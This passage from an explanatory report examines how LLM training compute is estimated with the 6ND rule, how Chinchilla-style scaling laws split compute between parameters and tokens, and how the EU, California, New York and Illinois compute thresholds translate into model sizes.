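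| 23.8 trillion | 10^25 FLOP | middle threshold |
| 238 trillion | 10^26 FLOP | highest threshold |

Llama 2 70B passed 10^23 FLOP after about 12% of its training. To reach 10^25, Meta would have had to train it on nearly 24 trillion tokens.

Its 2024 successor, Llama 3 70B, came much closer. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The 70B model has the same nominal size as Llama 2 70B, but its training took 7.5 times as much compute. The amount of text grew even more, because Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000, so each token covers more text on average.

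Longer contexts widen the gap between 6ND and a detailed count. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with some 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues found that 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. Attention takes a larger share of the compute in a narrower model. If Meta used the same mix of lengths for a 70B model, attention would add about 13% with masked positions skipped, for a total of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Such a model would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 21 trillion tokens, instead of the 24 trillion implied by 6ND.

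### Apertus, a recent model of the same size

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Its developers trained the first 70B version on 15 trillion tokens, and *Apertus* (2025) estimates the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% above 6ND. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GH200s, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, the chips could have done 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. This is above the 10^25 threshold, so, unlike with Llama 2, chip time alone doesn't show whether the run stayed below it. That also depends on the utilisation, which works out at 32%. The chips would have needed 47% to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

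For the 2026 version, the developers continued pre-training the finished 70B model on about 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). By the rule, this takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as for Llama 2 70B. It used 1.50 million GH200 chip-hours, only 13% fewer chip-hours than Llama 2 70B, although a GH200 has more than three times the peak speed of an A100. The implied utilisation is 16%.

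Most of this can be explained from the developers' logs. While training was running, the chips achieved 20% to 33% of their nominal peak. The supercomputer caps their power, so they could not have reached that peak. The chip-hours also include time for starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures, which lowered the effective rate by roughly 30%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and applied the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI suggests for large language models would get 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the rule's result.

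Extending the context window in four stages, up to 262,144 tokens, used another 0.22 trillion training tokens. Xu and colleagues list the FLOP/s and the tokens per second for each stage, and dividing the first by the second gives the compute per token. This is about 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP in the main stages, 9% more than 6N, and 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP in the last extension stage, more than three times 6N. The whole extension took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly double the 6ND estimate for its tokens, and brought the continued pre-training to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

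Pre-training the first version had already taken 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The two rounds of pre-training together took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP calculated from the model's size and the 2 trillion tokens of its latest main run.

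## How should model size and dataset size grow with compute?

For a given amount of compute, the rule C ≈ 6ND fixes only the product of parameters and tokens. Meta could have used the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP that went into Llama 2 70B to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, but that model would have had too few parameters to capture much of what is in the text. Training 700 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would have taken the same compute, but that is too little text to set the parameters well.

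The compute-optimal split between model size (N parameters) and dataset size (D tokens) gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute (C). For dense models, the best evidence suggests roughly 20 tokens per parameter, with N and D both growing about as the square root of C. Developers often train on far more tokens than that, mainly because small models are cheaper to run.

### The loss formula

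Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a trained model as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a model capacity-limited if it has too few parameters for its data, and data-limited if it has too little data for its parameters.

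The five constants have to come from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to more than 400 training runs. Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), found errors in that fit and re-estimated the constants from 240 of the runs.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
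| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

To see the trade-off, take a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 6ND for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give these losses (the terms may not add up exactly because of rounding):

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
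| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.175 | 2.028 |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean). Loss falls so slowly with compute that the small differences between the rows represent large differences in compute. By the same formula, a model with a good balance of parameters and training data would match the loss of the 280-billion-parameter model with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half the budget.

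### Where the exponents come from

Finding the best split takes a little calculus, which Pearce and Song set out in full. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/6N, and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. After multiplying through by N, this condition becomes

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in tokens raises it. Putting D = C/6N back in and solving for N gives

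N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents add up to 1 because N times D grows in proportion to C. The exponent for N has β in its numerator. If β is large, extra data quickly reduces the data term, so a growing budget needs relatively little extra data and more compute can go into parameters. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale.

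With the corrected constants, N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. For the budget in the table, the formula gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The part of the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.18 along the optimal path, so increasing compute tenfold cuts it by about a third.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The first influential answer, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was quite different. They concluded that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. They recommended training very large models and stopping well before the loss levels off.

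Developers followed this advice for about two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens (1.1 per parameter). Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens (0.5 per parameter).

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the optimal split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50 for N. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size for each budget. The exponent from this method was 0.49. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all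 the runs and got 0.46.

They then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists slightly different token counts and puts the two only 3% apart, at 5.46 × 10^23 and 5.63 × 10^23.

| Benchmark | Chinchilla | Gopher |
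|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 31.5% | 24.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Part of its lead may come from two other changes. DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the weights. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues made a cleaner comparison at 10^21 FLOP. They trained two models with the same batch size and learning rate, one roughly the size that Kaplan's law recommends (4.74 billion parameters) and one roughly the size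 that their own law recommends (2.80 billion). The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan's because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. Later experiments show that this was a minor cause of the difference.

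Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan's higher exponent to how his team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings and studied models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the count without them rises faster than the full count, and the optimal size appears to grow faster too. When Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's study with Chinchilla's loss formula, they got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

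Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to take Kaplan's set-up apart one piece at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for N fell like this:

| Cumulative change | Exponent for N | Optimal tokens per parameter, range over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
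| Count the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's set-up it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the optimal run for some of the smallest. Those models needed extra tokens to finish it, so small compute budgets seemed to require a lot of data. The batches were also too large for small models, which completed only a few hundred steps.

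Porian and colleagues thus attribute only part of the gap to parameter counting, while Pearce and Song attribute most of it. Kaplan's team first measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected it for batch size to get 0.73. Pearce and Song start from the corrected figure, and Porian and colleagues from the original. Both papers end up near 0.5 and find that learning-rate decay has little effect.

### What the replication corrected

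The three methods of Hoffmann and colleagues did not fully agree. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published loss formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the other two methods support 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for the exponent for N, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to achieve.

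DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered part of it from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which one of the lead authors at DeepMind confirmed. They also found that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

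The corrected exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the optimal ratio is about 20. The corrected third method therefore agrees with the first two, and Chinchilla's main result still holds.

More recent work mostly supports the equal split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and concluded that its guidance is robust. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that N grows as C^(1/2) in Chinchilla's data and in a separate set of runs called Farseer. It assumes that α and β are both one third, in which case the optimal ratio D/N is (B/A)³.

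The formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative on the Farseer runs. For models larger than those used for fitting, the alternative's prediction error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's (0.47 against 1.48). On the runs furthest from the fitted ones, its error was only slightly lower (2.32 against 2.46), so any extrapolation to the largest budgets should be treated with caution.

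### Twenty tokens per parameter

If D = 20N, the rule for training compute contains only one unknown:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²,

N = √(C/120).

For 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP this gives exactly 70 billion parameters. Since compute grows with the square of N, a budget ten times as large pays for a model only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan's exponents would have led to much larger models:

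| Compute | N and D at 20 tokens per parameter | N under Kaplan's law | D under Kaplan's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times each | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 10 times each | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times each | 155 times | 6.5 times |

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is an empirical average for particular data and a particular tokeniser. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how much text each token covers and found that the optimal amount of data is nearly constant in bytes per parameter, so the ratio in tokens changes with the tokeniser. Llama 3's tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. If the finding applies to these tokenisers, 20 Llama 2 tokens per parameter correspond to about 16 Llama 3 tokens.

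Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a lower optimal ratio for higher-quality data. For data other than ordinary text, the ratio may also change with compute. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which covers models trained on written descriptions of molecules, the optimal ratio falls steadily as compute rises from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP.

### Why developers train small models for longer

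A ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It takes no account of what happens after training. Every token that the finished model reads or writes costs about 2N FLOP, so a developer who expects many users has a reason to make N smaller. The total to minimise is then

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use).

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* in which users send and receive 2 trillion tokens. Processing them takes 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP with a 13-billion-parameter model and 2.8 × 10^22 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model needs about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more training to reach the same loss, but it still saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP overall, or 17% of the total for training and use. If the goal is to match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and users will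 need 10 trillion tokens, a model with 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much data as the compute-optimal one minimizes total compute, saving 28%.

These percentages are approximate, because Sardana and colleagues used Chinchilla's uncorrected constants and assumed that the developer can predict demand before training. Their experiments are more convincing. They trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout, but at high ratios it fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary runs would predict.

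Llama 3 8B is an extreme case of overtraining. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The corrected loss formula gives a rough idea of what Meta gained and lost. It predicts that a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would have the same loss as the 8B model. Training that model would take only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. But running it would cost about 5 × 10^10 FLOP more for every token, so the 8B model makes up for its extra training after roughly 11 trillion tokens of use. (The calculation stretches the formula far beyond the ratios behind it. If the results of Sardana and colleagues apply here, the equivalent model would be smaller than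 34 billion parameters and the break-even point later.)

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the small models were trained for so long because this makes them perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

### How Meta chose 405 billion parameters

For its largest model, Meta did aim for the compute-optimal size. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best size for each budget, and fitted a curve for the optimal number of tokens:

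D = 0.29 × C^0.53.

Meta then extrapolated this curve almost 4,000-fold, to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and reported an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. It chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

Putting 3.8 × 10^25 into the printed formula gives only 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of 0.538 instead of 0.53 would close the gap, but that difference is slightly larger than rounding alone can explain. This far beyond the data, the third decimal of the exponent can change the result by trillions of tokens.

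Meta's optimum has about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio. If the exponent for D is above one half, the ratio rises with compute. At 0.53, it rises by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. The formula C = 120N² would have given 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens for the same budget. The choice between the two allocations may not have mattered much, since Meta found that the curves of loss against model size become flatter at larger budgets.

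### Higher ratios in mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in C ≈ 6ND counts only the active parameters. The parameters that a given token skips still help the model store what it learns, so the optimal split between model size and data differs from that of a dense model. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) kept training compute fixed and varied the share of inactive experts. As that share rose, the optimal model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

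If the number of active parameters halves and compute stays the same, the developer can train on twice as many tokens, which quadruples the number of tokens per active parameter. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same total size and the same compute. A mixture-of-experts model that needs a fifth of the dense model's compute per token has to process five times as many tokens to use the same total compute.

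DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 670 per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Applying C = 120N² to its pre-training compute alone, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, gives an estimate of about 280 billion parameters, nearly six times the active count and less than a fifth of the total.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) derived a scaling law from more than 300 models and tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, which was over seven times as compute-efficient as its dense equivalent. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, in which the optimal share of active parameters fell as total size grew. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) finds that developers have moved in the same direction, with total parameters growing faster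 than active ones in recent large models.

No single ratio has replaced 20 tokens per parameter, partly because the best design depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that memorisation improves with more parameters and more inactive experts, while reasoning performance peaks near that ratio and declines at lower ones. With limited data, models that activate a larger share of their experts did better at reasoning.

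### When text runs short

All of these laws assume that the developer can get as much fresh text as the optimum requires. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their data and left repeated passes to future work. If a developer has 15 trillion usable tokens, one pass is enough to train a model with 750 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, which takes 6.75 × 10^25 FLOP. With ten times that compute, the optimal run would need 47 trillion tokens.

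The developer could keep the 15 trillion tokens and use all the additional compute for a larger model, but by the corrected loss formula, the data term would stay at about 0.03 however large the model became. The developer could instead train on the same text several times. The formula is based on runs without repetition, though, so it doesn't show how much a second or third pass would reduce the loss.

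*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studies this situation with 1.3, 13 and 130 billion unique tokens. It compares dense models with sparse ones, here meaning models in which some weights are zero. With the supply of text fixed, dense models gained more from additional parameters, while sparse models gained more from additional passes over the text and performed better overall. These datasets are much smaller than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. If the pattern holds at that scale, a shortage of text would push developers of dense models back towards larger models with fewer unique tokens per parameter.

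## What model sizes do the legal thresholds correspond to?

The laws set their thresholds in training compute, not in parameters, so each threshold corresponds to a range of model sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 29 billion parameters, 10^25 at 289 billion and 10^26 at 913 billion. At 1,875 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta used for Llama 3 8B, it reaches the same thresholds at about 3, 30 and 94 billion parameters.

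### The European Union: 10^23 and 10^25

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, Article 51(2) presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

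Above this threshold, the provider (the company or body that puts the model on the market under its own name) has extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties apply even if the model is released as open source.

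The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Notification can therefore be required before training starts. Developers plan their chip use well in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run. The notification includes that estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

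A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Evidence could include benchmark results far below those of the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Safety measures that the provider has added are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

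The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the guidelines rather than the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since that is hard to check, the guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeded the threshold and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text.

The Commission calls this test "indicative" because it has exceptions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech passes the test with 10^24 FLOP because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose. In another, a weather model with the same training compute fails the test because it produces none of the listed outputs. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

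Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers that meet certain conditions have only the last two duties.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick. It changed the number after a public consultation because several of the smaller models it had used to set the draft threshold were research projects by academic groups and non-profits. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

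The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the 10^25 threshold stayed the same. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one as of April.

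### The United States: 10^26

California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

SB 53 has two sets of duties, and the first applies to every frontier developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously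 injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

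A company can become a frontier developer before it has used 10^26 operations, because the definition covers anyone who has started to train a model and intends to use that much compute.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same $500 million revenue test as California. From 2028, the Illinois law also requires independent auditors to examine each large frontier developer every year, a requirement that California and New York lack, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

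The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which the Trump administration has rescinded. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The EU's 10^23 threshold is separate and concerns models that generate language, images or video. The Trump administration's own executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without specifying a compute threshold, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

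South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP, as one of several conditions for its safety duties.

| Threshold | Source | Main effect above it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Model is probably general-purpose; documentation and copyright duties | In use, not binding |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption of systemic risk; testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
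| 10^26 operations | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | Enacted September 2025 |
| 10^26 operations | New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| 10^26 operations | Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus yearly audits of large developers | Enacted July 2026, audits from 2028 |
| 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded |

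### Errors in secondary sources

Specialists also mix up these thresholds. The Mondaq note, for example, gives 10^25 FLOP as the EU's threshold for regulating a "general-purpose AI model", but that is the threshold for systemic risk. A provider that relied on the note could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that it had no duties under this part of the Act, although the training compute would be 50 times the indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

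BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), another law firm's note, gives both EU numbers correctly. But right after mentioning 10^25 it adds that "this threshold" is typical for a model with one billion parameters. The Commission made that remark about 10^23. A quick calculation exposes the slip. To use 10^25 FLOP on one billion parameters, a developer would need

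10^25 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 tokens,

or 1,700 trillion, which is about 50 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

The CSIS report explains FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", which is a measure of speed. On that reading, the 10^26 threshold would describe a computer with about 100 billion H100 chips.

### From training compute to model size

To get a model size from a threshold, one also needs the number of tokens per parameter, r. With D = r × N, the rule becomes

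C = 6 × N × (r × N) = 6 × r × N²,

N = √(C / 6r).

Take the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a ratio of 200 tokens per parameter:

N = √(10^25 / (6 × 200)) = √(8.33 × 10^21) ≈ 9.13 × 10^10.

This is a model with about 91.3 billion parameters, trained on 200 × 91.3 billion ≈ 18.3 trillion tokens. As a check, 6 × 9.13 × 10^10 × 1.83 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25.

The table gives the model size for each threshold at three ratios of training tokens to parameters, with the number of tokens in brackets. A ratio of 20 is compute-optimal for dense models, and the two higher ratios represent overtrained models.

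| Tokens per parameter | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 billion (0.58 trillion) | 289 billion (5.8 trillion) | 913 billion (18 trillion) |
| 200 | 9.1 billion (1.8 trillion) | 91 billion (18 trillion) | 289 billion (58 trillion) |
| 1,875 | 3.0 billion (5.6 trillion) | 30 billion (56 trillion) | 94 billion (177 trillion) |

Raising the ratio from 20 to 1,875 makes the model at each threshold about 9.7 times smaller.

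Three of the combinations in the table are unrealistic for now because they need 56, 58 and 177 trillion tokens. To reach those totals, a developer would have to find or generate much more data, or repeat the same data several times. Few developers publish their token counts, but the highest in the Commission's examples is 36 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion. A dense 30-billion-parameter model could therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP in theory, but it would be an unusual project.

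It can be more practical to start from the amount of data a developer has. With D fixed, N = C/6D, and the model size grows in direct proportion to the threshold:

| Training tokens | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 8.3 billion | 833 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 1.1 billion | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 36 trillion | 0.46 billion | 46 billion | 463 billion |

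Almost any useful language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, exceeds 10^23 FLOP. With that much data, a dense model needs more than 111 billion parameters to exceed 10^25 FLOP and more than a trillion to exceed 10^26.

6ND leaves out attention, so all these sizes are slightly too large. If attention adds 10% to the compute, the model that just reaches a threshold at a given ratio of tokens to parameters is about 5% smaller, since √1.1 ≈ 1.05.

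### How 10^23 came to stand for one billion parameters

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 29 billion parameters. The Commission's model is smaller because it is trained on far more data for its size, 16.7 trillion tokens or about 16,700 per parameter.

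The guidelines justify the number with eight unnamed models. For six of them, all language models, the Commission discloses both parameters and tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 11,700 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
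| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,200 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Model A has the most parameters of the six models but is the only one below the threshold. Model C is above it with less than a sixth as many parameters. Model G's developer had only 61 billion distinct tokens but made 164 passes over them during training. If the six models had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter, none would have come near 10^23 FLOP.

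The Commission estimated the training compute of the other two models from chip time. The estimate for Model B, an image generator, is about 10^23 FLOP. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission put its compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest figure in the list.

That figure is hard to believe. By the 6ND rule, the developer would have trained model H on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list. More likely, the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or the chip-hours include work other than training this one model. If model H saw 36 trillion tokens, the total was 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the utilisation 16%. With 15 trillion tokens, it would have needed only 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The case for 10^23 does not depend on model H, since five of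 the six language models in the table are above that number anyway. But a provider close to a threshold can get a very wrong estimate by assuming a utilisation figure.

### A flaw in the official formula

The guidelines recommend the rule used in this calculation, written as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters. They limit it to "some dense large" transformer-based language models. The word "dense" rightly excludes mixture-of-experts models.

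The definition of "large" is more problematic. A footnote calls a model large if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This is meant to ensure that attention adds negligible compute. But for a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900, and every modern language model has more parameters than that.

The condition resembles one in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which the guidelines cite, but there it applies to the model's width, not its number of parameters. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, attention adds 133% to 6ND even if the software skips masked positions. If a provider trained such a model entirely on contexts of that length and relied on the footnote alone, the official formula could give 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually took 1.05 × 10^25, and the provider could fail to notice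 that it had crossed the threshold. Few developers train this way, and providers can count attention as well, since the guidelines allow any sufficiently accurate method.

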